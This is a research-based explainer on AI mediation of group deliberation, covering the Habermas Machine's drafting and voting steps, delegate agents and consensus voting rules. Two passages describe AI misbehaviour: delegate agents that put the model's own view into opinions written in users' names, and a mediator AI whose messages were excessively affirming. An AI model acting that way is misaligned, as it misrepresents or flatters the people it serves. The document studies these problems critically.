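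Tessler and colleagues describe an AI "expert on tap" that could answer each person's questions at any hour and in plain language. In one version they describe, the assistant works from documents that the organisers have vetted, so the organisers keep roughly the control they would have over a briefing. In the other, it searches the web, and much of that control passes to the company that built the assistant.

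Even the first version is less closely tied to its documents than it looks. Sharoff explains that what a model has learned from its much larger training data can override the documents it is supposed to rely on. Restricting the assistant to what the documents explicitly state would prevent this, but it could then no longer draw ordinary inferences. It also has to reword legal or bureaucratic documents for most readers, which takes its answers further from the source.

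Private conversations with an assistant are also harder to scrutinise than a printed briefing, which is the same for everyone and which an opponent of the policy can read and complain about. An assistant may give 200 people 200 slightly different accounts that nobody else sees. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching can build rapport and so increase the risk of manipulation. Keeping the conversations for an independent reviewer would help, although participants would have to know this before they began.

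Fact-checking by participants avoids handing the job to an expert or a company. The same paper describes a possible side discussion in which people challenge one another's factual claims, AI helps them find sources, and an aggregation method like the Habermas Machine's selects the notes with broad support. But this again substitutes broad support for evidence. A council with little money may do better with a two-page briefing approved by one supporter and one opponent of the policy.

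### When agreement is evidence of being right

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be correct. The question must have a right answer, each person must be more likely than not to find it, and people must judge independently, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If five people are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. With 101 such people, the figure rises to about 98%. If 100 of the 101 copy the first, it drops back to 60%, even though all 101 agree. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent people does worse than any one of them, and is right about 32% of the time.

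The result applies to whether a lower speed limit prevents deaths, but not to whether quiet streets matter more than quick journeys, because the second question has no correct answer in the sense the result requires. Most public questions involve both facts and values, and a group statement that does not separate them makes it hard to know which of the two people have agreed on.

In a mediated session, the opinions people write first are the closest thing to independent judgments, although people who read the same newspapers may share the same errors. Tessler and colleagues found that the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more the others' starting positions influenced their later ratings. A mediator is supposed to achieve this, but it means that greater unanimity at the end adds no independent evidence that the group is right. Counting how many people arrived at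 a view separately requires using the opinions they held at the start.

A group can become more accurate even when its members lose their independence. If the same five people exchange information and each becomes right 75% of the time, they will do better than the 68% they managed separately, even if they now all think alike. But this depends on the exchange making people better informed, which agreement alone cannot show. Organisers can at least collect private views before discussion starts. Anthis and colleagues begin with separate interviews for this reason, following older methods of group decision-making that try to prevent groupthink and stop the first speaker from framing the discussion.

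### Reflection before discussion

AI might also help people examine what they already think, without supplying facts or writing for them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short neutral primer on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

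Participants spent the next seven minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers had instructed it to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. If someone asked it for a fact, it told them to look it up. Others answered the same kinds of question in writing, without AI. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text with two people from the same condition.

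A language model scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, a Type I measure of how people justify their positions, how much respect they show and whether they try to build consensus. The groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, a small to moderate effect, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups.

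In the 303 groups that contained both a supporter and an opponent of the policy, discussion quality was 0.38 standard deviations higher with the chatbot than with the video. In the 88 one-sided groups, it was similar across all three conditions. This is encouraging for anyone planning a consultation on a contested issue, and it suggests that reflection is no substitute for inviting people who disagree.

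Written reflection without AI made people less confident that they understood the policy, which may be healthy, but it also left them with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. People who used the chatbot reported more empathy for the other side and a better grasp of its reasons than people who reflected in writing. These differences were small, at 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations, and after the discussion the three conditions looked alike on most survey measures.

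The chatbot also affected when people reconsidered their views. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of its users moved at least one point on the seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those writing alone and 17.4% of those watching the video. By the end of the discussion, the average size and direction of the total movement were about the same in all three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. This is reassuring for these three policies and this carefully instructed chatbot, but an ordinary commercial assistant, built to answer questions, might behave differently.

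The main result also calls for caution because the same language model, Gemma 4, both ran the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured a style of argument it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of a second model and had people check a sample of 108 messages, and both checks supported the scoring. But the index does not measure whether what people said was true. Better-justified arguments can still rest on wrong figures, so a process that uses a reflection chatbot also needs a source of facts.

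### AI agents that contribute in a person's place

*Habermolt* describes a public platform where each user has an AI agent that can take part in discussions for them, whereas everything so far assumes that participants take part themselves. The agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. At intervals the user has chosen, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion in the user's name. Users can also send their agent into a particular discussion, in which case it interviews them about the topic first.

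Under a strict standard, which the paper takes from earlier work by Jarrett and colleagues, the group should reach the same outcome with such an agent as it would have with the person present. The platform's builders had no way to observe this, so they looked instead at how similar the opinions in each discussion were, reasoning that agents faithful to different people should say different things.

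Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in a discussion began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own software were just as uniform, and those with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

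Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from the platform's own agents working from memory. Similarity is also an indirect sign of misrepresentation, since users of one platform may agree about many things. Still, people with different histories do not usually open with the same phrase. The most likely explanation is that the model's own view of the topic filled the gaps in its information about the user. In Condorcet's terms, 36 such opinions may provide little more evidence than one.

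Users could correct all this, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, only eight ever revised one, even though a weekly email pointed them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the platform cannot distinguish satisfaction from inattention. Correcting an agent's memory also affects only future contributions. Earlier opinions based on the same mistake stay in their discussions until the user finds and revises each one.

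Anthis and colleagues asked people what they thought of being represented this way. In their experiment, 746 participants went through three processes for dividing a budget between AI safety priorities: discussing it themselves with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred sending an agent to using the single AI. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The experiment did not include the most obvious alternative, a discussion with other people.

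Their simulations also showed that agents do not represent everyone equally well. An agent had more influence on the budget if it spoke later, or if its client told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. The model mattered too. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 were more influential than the other four kinds, and those built on Mistral Large were less influential. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, would therefore have an advantage unrelated to their reasons. Giving every participant the same model and word limit could reduce this advantage.

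Before turning to budgets, Anthis and colleagues asked agents to draft policy statements in open discussion. The agents agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 trials, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied with the result. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority meant less for another, which gave the agents something to disagree about. A council that let agents write its group statement might get unanimity just as quickly without learning anything about its residents.

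The council could require a person to answer questions on the topic and approve the text before their delegated opinion counts. That would prevent much of the misrepresentation. It would also remove most of the appeal of delegation, since an agent that works from memory is meant to join discussions its user has never heard of.

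## How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement and how it performed

The Habermas Machine turns participants' opinions into a group statement. It writes many drafts and holds a simulated election among them, using a model's predictions of how each participant would vote. The participants then vote on the few drafts that do best. Tessler and colleagues tested the system in 2023 and published the results in the journal Science in October 2024. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and are still the main evidence on how well this kind of mediator works.

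### From private opinions to a winning statement

Each round covers one question and lasts about 15 minutes. Up to five people write their opinions in private, and a language model (the generative model) writes 16 candidate statements from them. A second model, the reward model, takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and scores how much that person is likely to agree with the candidate. For a group of five, this produces 80 scores, which the software converts into a predicted ranking of the candidates for each person.

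The Schulze method combines the rankings by comparing the candidates two at a time and counting how many people prefer each. A candidate that beats all the others wins. If the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method gives priority to the larger victories.

The designers wanted a rule that keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five people in the housing group prefer any of three almost identical drafts for conditional subsidies to the only draft against subsidies, but each has a different favourite among the three. If only first choices counted, the draft against subsidies would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, it loses to each of the others by three to two.

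The explainer *habermas machine* says the software repeats this procedure to produce four winners, and participants see only those. If each run starts from 16 new drafts, they see four of 64. Participants rank the four, and the Schulze method picks a winner from these real rankings. Each participant then writes a private critique of the winner, and the system produces four revised statements for another vote.

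| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Each person writes a short text | The participant |
| Drafting | The generative model writes 16 candidates | The model |
| Predicted rankings | The reward model estimates how each person would rank them | A prediction in place of each participant |
| Simulated election | The Schulze method picks a winner | A formula applied to predictions |
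| First vote | The group ranks four of these winners | The participants, through the same formula |
| Critique | Each person comments on the top statement | The participant |
| Revision | Drafting and the simulated election run again, using the critiques, the opinions and the first winner | The models |
| Second vote | The group ranks four revised statements | The participants, through the same formula |
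| Final choice | Each person compares the initial winner with the revised one | The participant |

Participants can vote down any statement they see, but they can't bring back a draft that lost in the simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences between statements, while some other systems ask for them directly. Asking directly would be a lot of work here, because participants would have to read 64 drafts. At the machine's usual length, that is about 8,000 words, much of it repetitive.

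The quality of the shortlist also depends on the drafts. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system did not ensure that the drafts covered the range of opinion in the group. It only prevented exact duplicates.

### How the designers trained the two models

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The generative model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the reward model has 1.4 billion. Their training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions.

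These people rated the quality of each statement's argument, whether or not they agreed with it, and ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them. The designers trained the generative model on statements with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7, so it learned to write what people consider a well-argued statement. They trained the reward model on the rankings, so it learned to predict which statement people would agree with. The generative model was trained in three cycles, with new participants and roughly 5,000 examples in each.

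The reward model learned from pairs of statements, and each ranking of four statements gives six pairs. The designers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. If the reward model gives two statements scores of *a* and *b* for a particular person, the probability that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible.

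The designers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. They later reported that the simulated election, which predicts which draft people would accept, contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements, more than good drafting did.

Specialised training helped with those predictions. The small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the designers used without further training, whether they asked Gemini for a ranking or inferred one from the probability it assigned to each statement's wording. Both Gemini methods still did better than chance. Models have improved so much since then that the comparison is a poor guide to how a current one would do.

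### The comparison with human mediators

For the best-known experiment, the designers recruited 439 people in 75 groups of about six and randomly picked one person in each group as mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements. They also earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's, which could raise their basic pay by about half. In each round, the other participants compared one statement from the mediator with one from the Habermas Machine, and there was no critique round.

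Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. A statistical model estimated the probability of preferring the machine's statement at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Participants also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher.

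The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, although the designers had tried to get the mediators to write more. Length affected the ratings and explains some of the machine's lead, but the machine still led in endorsement after the designers adjusted for length.

The designers then showed the statements to 155 outside raters, who found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The result is therefore good evidence that people slightly preferred the machine's text, but it provides no evidence that the machine was fairer.

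The mediators also had a harder job, because each wrote a single statement, while the machine could choose the most promising of 16 after training on thousands of earlier judgments. The comparison is reasonable for an organiser who would otherwise ask a volunteer to write the summary. But a professional mediator would normally question the parties and go back to them with proposals, which the experiment did not allow.

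The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to Science. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary from an AI ethics research group, they argued that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective. People might not realise that its results depend on human choices, such as the ranking method and how the designers tuned the models. Participants in the study knew that an algorithm generated the group statements. Researchers could measure the effect by labelling some human statements as machine-written and some machine statements as human-written.

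### What the critiques added

In three further sets of sessions, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants compared the winning statements from before and after the critiques. They preferred the revised statement in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases. This preference held when the designers controlled for length.

People may value a text more when they have worked on it, so the designers ran another experiment to rule this out as an explanation. All 245 participants wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that did not receive these. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, again after controlling for length. Since everyone had made the same effort, the content of the critiques must have made the difference. This is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because the two versions differed only in whether they received the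 critiques.

It also suggests that organisers who are short of time should hesitate to cut the critique stage. If they collected opinions once and published the machine's first statement, they would be using the version that about two-thirds of participants liked less.

### Whether groups became less divided

The designers measured division as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of the question. A group that splits four to one scores 60 (80 minus 20), and a unanimous group scores 100. On average, this index rose by about eight points over a session. When one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the index rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such move in every five discussions.

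Another 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their index fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change. The designers conclude that mediation reduces division more than exposure to other people's views does. However, these groups skipped the critique stage, so they spent less time working through the question. They also could not reply to the opinions they read, so the result does not show that the machine works better than a conversation.

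Unlike the Habermas Machine, the chatbot in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* kept the conversation between people and helped them reflect before it began. Nobody appears to have tested the two approaches against each other.

Participants' own accounts are harder to interpret than the index. After two-thirds of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. After 60% of rounds, they reported no change of view. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people preferred the group's text without thinking that their views had changed. Some of them may have found it better written than what they had typed in five minutes.

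*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discussion, calls the study's result "underdetermined" because high rankings could mean either that participants worked through their differences or that the machine produced wording nobody minded. It recommends an evaluation in the style of the Deliberative Reason Index. Researchers using the index ask people separately about the considerations that matter to them and the policies they prefer, then check whether people who agree on the considerations also agree on the policies. If a group's policy preferences converged but remained unrelated to its members' reasons, the wording would be the more likely explanation for the high rankings.

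### Majority and minority influence

A mediator that maximises approval could write what the majority wants. To check for this, the designers used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each question, they took a sentence answering yes, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one answering no, and drew a line between the two embeddings. They then located every opinion and group statement along that line.

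Suppose four people have opinions at 0.8 on the line and the fifth is at 0.2. A statement that weighted all five equally would be at 0.68. If the actual statement is at 0.62, that corresponds to a weight of 30% for the fifth person instead of 20%. The designers estimated these weights across many groups at once.

Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, almost exactly proportional to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The designers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority then objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's views.

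If that is right, the extra weight depends on dissenters writing critiques. *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the participant who disagreed with the rest stopped contributing at the critique stage. The revised statements hardly differed from the initial winning statement.

Although the statements came to favour minorities, participants' opinions shifted, on balance, towards majorities. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The designers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved.

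The embedding measure has several limitations. A person's position on the line accounts for only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own agreement with the question. The position reflects only support or opposition, so a statement in the housing group could drop the requirement to have a job, which two participants had insisted on, and stay at the same point on the line. A vague statement may land near the middle and look like a fair compromise. An average weight of 0.36 can also include groups whose minority had no influence.

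In 2026 the designers called the measure "imperfect" because common ground often involves a new framing of the issue that no mixture of the original opinions would produce. The outside raters offer a partial check because they read the statements in full, and they did not find that the machine included minority views any better than the human mediators did. However, they rated initial statements, so we do not know how readers would judge the revised ones.

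### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the participants had signed up through an online research platform. For the assembly, the designers recruited 200 people with the help of the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects people by lottery. The group reflected the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Small groups discussed the same nine questions, so the designers could see whether opinions in separate groups moved in the same direction.

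Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and groups again became less divided. The designers found some evidence of a common shift on five questions. One was the change on asylum, and another was a rise in support for reducing the prison population, from 60% to 75%. The evidence was weaker for the other three, where support rose from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride, from 77% to 85% for a higher minimum wage, and from 75% to 80% for reaching net zero emissions. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, which could be due to chance.

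The designers describe the analysis as exploratory. The assembly had no comparison group that considered the same questions without the machine, so some of the change could come from thinking about an issue for 15 minutes. The designers checked whether groups moved more when the statements they saw leaned towards agreement, and found no significant relationship. The estimated relationship was positive, though, so the check doesn't rule out some influence from the machine.

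### What the experiments leave open

Nothing depended on the statements, so participants had little reason to misrepresent their views. The system treats their stated opinions as sincere. If the housing group's statement decided who received a subsidy, an applicant might exaggerate an opinion to shift the statement in their favor. Tessler and colleagues warn that people who use the system repeatedly may learn to manipulate it, and they leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real.

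Their 2026 paper proposes working in layers to handle groups larger than five. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one text against a thousand opinions. But the first layer already uses groups twice as large as any in the experiments, and nobody has shown that a table's statement can represent its members at the next level.

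All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and discussed British issues. The designers have no particular reason to think the results depend on this, but the reward model was trained to predict these participants' preferences, and people over 65 were underrepresented among them. An organiser elsewhere would need to test the model's predictions on local people first. The designers measured opinion only immediately before and after each session, so it is also unknown how long the changes of opinion lasted.

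### Later systems and experiments

The designers have published their questions and training data, but no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. Later work has mostly built new systems or studied other kinds of mediation.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) presents a method that builds a statement a word or a few letters at a time, guided by a language model for each participant. It outperformed an adapted Habermas Machine, which used instructions to a general model in place of the original's special training, on a measure of how well a statement serves the worst-off participant. The new method searched for statements that do well by that same standard of fairness, which accounts for part of its advantage.

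*Habermolt* keeps the Schulze method but replaces the central drafter with AI agents that both write and rank candidate statements. A new candidate starts in the middle of each existing ranking and stays there until the agents review it. The platform's builders compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten discussions, with two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on.

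*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in live group chats, where groups of three divided real donations between charities, worth $7,200 in total. Of the 879 participants, 675 were in a study that included groups with no facilitator. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants consistently preferred it. This suggests that satisfaction with a mediator is not reliable evidence that it helped people agree.

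*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit on a task with a right answer. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member had some information the others lacked. The AI did not know who the best candidate was. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be settling too soon. All three members chose correctly in 15 of 46 groups without AI, and in 26 of 46 with it.

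The result was the same whether the AI wrote to each person privately or to the whole group. But groups with AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and only a unanimous correct vote counted as a success, so some of the gain may come from groups agreeing more often rather than from better judgment.

Studies have compared AI with human mediators in two-party disputes, a different task from drafting a group statement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In disputes with more scope for mutual gain, sellers did better with the AI. The Habermas Machine looks for a text that people will accept, but does not negotiate trade-offs.

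AI can also make people less flexible. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), either a human mediator or an AI prepared people for a negotiation. People who prepared with the AI came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who prepared with a human came to see them as less important. The AI included affirming remarks in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators, and users complained that it was "too positive". The researchers then rewrote the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more.

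## Choosing the rule that selects the consensus

A mediator may have 16 drafts and a prediction of how every participant would rate each one, but it still needs a rule for choosing among them. Different rules can select different drafts from the same predicted ratings.

Suppose a council asks five residents about help for first-time buyers. Draft A would subsidise all first-time buyers, Draft B would subsidise only those on low wages, and Draft C would keep the matter under review. The residents rate each draft from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

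| Draft | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

### Four rules, three winners

**Highest average.** If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the ratings that *n* people give a draft, its score is (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*. Draft B has the highest score, so it wins. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each rate A one point higher than B, but Person 4 rates it four points lower and Person 5 one point lower. This rule follows the utilitarian view of fairness, in which everyone's satisfaction counts equally and a large loss for one person can outweigh small gains for several. It only makes sense if a point means the same to everyone, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Person 1 could report 7 for A and 3 for B, and A would win by 4.2 to 4.0.

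**Highest rating from the least satisfied person.** The score is min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ), and Draft C wins because nobody rates it below 4. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for whichever arrangement is best for the worst-off person. This rule also requires comparing people, but only to identify who is least satisfied, not by how much. Its weakness here is that it selects C even though nobody actively supports it and four of the five would rather have B. Organisers who use this rule should also require a minimum level of active support.

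Bakker and colleagues treat these two rules as the ends of one scale:

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. At α = 0 the formula gives the average rating, and as α grows the result approaches the lowest rating. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the score is instead the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratings. Draft B still wins at α = 1, with 4.2 against 4.0 for C and 2.9 for A, but C overtakes B once α passes roughly 1.5. The council can't determine the right α by measurement, so choosing one is a value judgment.

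The Habermas Machine uses the **Schulze method**, a ranked-choice rule that considers only the order in which each person ranks the drafts. Let *d*(X, Y) be the number of people who rank X above Y. A path from X to Y is a chain of drafts in which each beats the next, and its strength is the smallest *d* between consecutive drafts. Let *p*(X, Y) be the strength of the strongest path from X to Y, or zero if there is none. X wins if *p*(X, Y) ≥ *p*(Y, X) for every other draft Y.

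Draft A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it wins outright. The paths matter only when the results form a cycle. Suppose that among seven people A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, but the path from A through B to C has a strength of 5, so A wins.

The Schulze method applies majority rule. It doesn't compare how strongly different people feel, so Person 4's drop from 5 to 1 counts for no more than Person 1's step from 5 to 6. People therefore have no incentive to inflate a rating, though in some elections they can still gain by misreporting their order. A bare majority can also impose a statement that everyone else detests.

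**Group-informed consensus.** Polis looks for statements with support in every opinion group. If *N* members of a group voted on a statement and *A* of them agreed, the group's smoothed share of agreement is (*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2). The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing a share of exactly 0% or 100%. Polis then multiplies the shares across the groups.

Take Persons 1 to 3 as one opinion group and Persons 4 and 5 as the other, and count a rating of 5 or more as agreement:

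- Draft A scores 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.2.
- Draft B scores 4/5 × 2/4 = 0.4.
- Draft C scores 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05.

B wins, even though the smoothing inflates A's score because the groups are so small. If the groups had 300 and 200 people voting in the same proportions, A would score about 0.005 and B about 0.5.

This rule applies fairness between groups, so a group of 20 has as much power to defeat a statement as a group of 2,000. It counts only whether people agree, not how strongly they feel. But the result depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it put Person 4 with the first three and left Person 5 alone, B would still win, but only by 0.28 to 0.22.

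| Rule | Winner | View of fairness | Does it compare strength of feeling between people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | B | Maximise total satisfaction | Yes, point for point |
| Least satisfied person | C | Protect whoever is worst off | Only to find who is least satisfied |
| Schulze | A | Follow the majority's order of preference | No |
| Group-informed consensus | B | Seek support in every opinion group | No, it counts agreement only |

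### Copies of the same draft

A language model asked for 16 drafts may write several that are nearly the same. In voting theory, options are clones if every voter ranks them consecutively. The Schulze method is independent of clones, which means that adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set of clones.

The average rule and the least-satisfied rule score each draft separately, so adding copies of a draft doesn't change the result as long as people rate the copies alike. Polis also scores statements separately, but it forms its opinion groups from the votes on all of them, so twenty versions of one statement could change who belongs to which group.

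In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) give an example in which independence of clones, an appealing property, does harm. A model writes 99 neutral statements that voters see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. Schulze in effect treats the 99 as a single option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it, however rarely the model would write such a thing. They add that the protection covers only exact clones. Drafts that people rank almost alike can still affect a Schulze result in unpredictable ways, and language models mostly produce near-copies.

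### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi and colleagues object more generally that Schulze "is inherently majoritarian". Minorities did influence the Habermas Machine's statements on average, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every group. They use the proportional veto core, a guarantee taken from the economist Hervé Moulin.

The principle is that a group's power to block a draft should match its size. A coalition with a share *t* of the participants can block a draft if its members all prefer the same set of other drafts to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − *t* of all the drafts. Persons 4 and 5 are 40% of the residents, so they need to agree on more than 60% of the drafts. Both prefer B and C to A, and two drafts out of three is 67%, so they can block A. Persons 1, 2 and 3 can block C in the same way. No coalition can block B, so it is the only acceptable choice.

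With a language model, "everything on offer" means all the statements it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write them. In the insult example, the neutral statements make up 99% of the total weight, so any coalition of more than 1% of the voters whose members all prefer those statements can block the insult.

To find an acceptable statement, the system first draws a large number of drafts. It then picks a participant at random and removes that person's least favourite draft, repeating this step until one draft remains. The number of drafts depends on how much error the organisers will tolerate, not on the size of the population, which is convenient for a national consultation.

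However, the paper's formula gives a requirement of about 10,800 drafts for 95% confidence and an error of up to ten percentage points in the blocking threshold. This is the worst case, and fewer will often be enough. But no resident is going to find the worst of 10,800 paragraphs, so in practice a model would have to predict which one a resident would consider worst.

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze voting rule sometimes chose statements that fell well short of their standard. Language models asked to write common-ground statements directly did well, but only when the researchers had tuned them to the population. The test doesn't show how often real groups would want to use a veto.

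The guarantee also gives power to whoever sets up the drafting model. If nearly all its drafts favour subsidies, opponents will rarely agree on enough alternatives to block a pro-subsidy draft. Chooi and colleagues accept that the participants must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable, but a council would need a way to check that they do.

### When the model misreads someone

The table at the start of this section shows the residents' real ratings, but a mediator that screens drafts before anyone reads them has only predicted ratings. Suppose the model predicts that Person 3 would rate A at 4, when the real rating is 6. Person 3 now seems to prefer B, so B beats A by three to two and the winner under Schulze changes from A to B. The winners under the other three rules stay the same.

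Other mistakes would change the result under other rules. If the model read Person 4's rating of A as 4 instead of 1, A's average would rise to 4.6 and A would win under the averaging rule, while the Schulze result would stay the same. The least-satisfied rule depends on a single rating for each draft, so one mistaken 1 for Draft C would make B win.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) measured how large such mistakes are. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a person's written views on abortion and ratings of four statements, and had it predict the person's rating of a fifth. Across 500 predictions, its average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It rarely got the order wrong when the ratings were more than one point apart, but Person 3's ratings of A and B are exactly one point apart.

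These participants also gave far more information than the Habermas Machine receives. They spent a median of 26 minutes on their answers, while the DeepMind experiments allowed at most five minutes for an opinion. Newer models probably predict better from the same text, but no model can recover preferences that participants never expressed.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest two ways to limit the damage. The system could use a range of possible ratings for each person instead of one best guess, which would make it more cautious about people whose ratings are hard to predict. It could also use a formula whose result a few wrong inputs would not easily change. They concede that neither would fully correct a model that is biased against certain people. An easier precaution is to check whether small changes in the predictions would change the winner and, if so, show the residents both drafts.

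### Whether the rule changed anything in practice

Bakker and colleagues tested with real participants whether the choice of rule matters. They had varied α at random during training so that their system could work with any setting. The system then chose statements by the average, by the α = 1 formula and by the least satisfied person, and participants rated the results. None of the rules did best by its own standard, though each should have. The only statistically significant difference was that statements chosen by the average did better for the least satisfied person than statements chosen to please that person.

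The researchers think the rules mostly selected the same statements, because drafts with a high average also tended to satisfy the strongest dissenters. They also found that in 40.8% of the rounds that began with a divided group, the main system produced at least one statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. This supports their explanation, because the rules' choices differ little when such a draft is available. Prediction error probably contributed too, since the least-satisfied rule depends heavily on one uncertain score.

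The finding applies to one 2022 system choosing among 16 drafts from a single model, so it does not establish that the rule never matters. Bakker and colleagues say only that they cannot show a difference, and they did not test Schulze, the rule that gives a different result from the others in the housing example.

Having some selection step did help, since participants agreed more with the chosen statements than with single drafts from the same model. The gain was modest, about the same as from replacing a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, which won 59.4% of comparisons. The complete system beat models given only instructions in more than 70% of comparisons. Participants also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time.

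A rule can reflect only the views that are fed into it. The researchers secretly left one or two participants' opinions out of some statements, and those participants rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale. They rated the statements' quality almost the same.

Changing the whole method can have a more visible effect than changing the rule. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* gives several methods the same three opinions on whether this is a golden age of democracy. One is that the golden age is long gone, another is that democracy is more widespread than ever, and the third is simply yes. One method's statement calls the idea "complex and contentious". Another says that we are not living in a golden age, although two of the three opinions lean the other way. The methods differ in how they write as well as how they choose,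 so we can't tell from this example how much of the difference is due to the rule.

### Several statements in proportion to support

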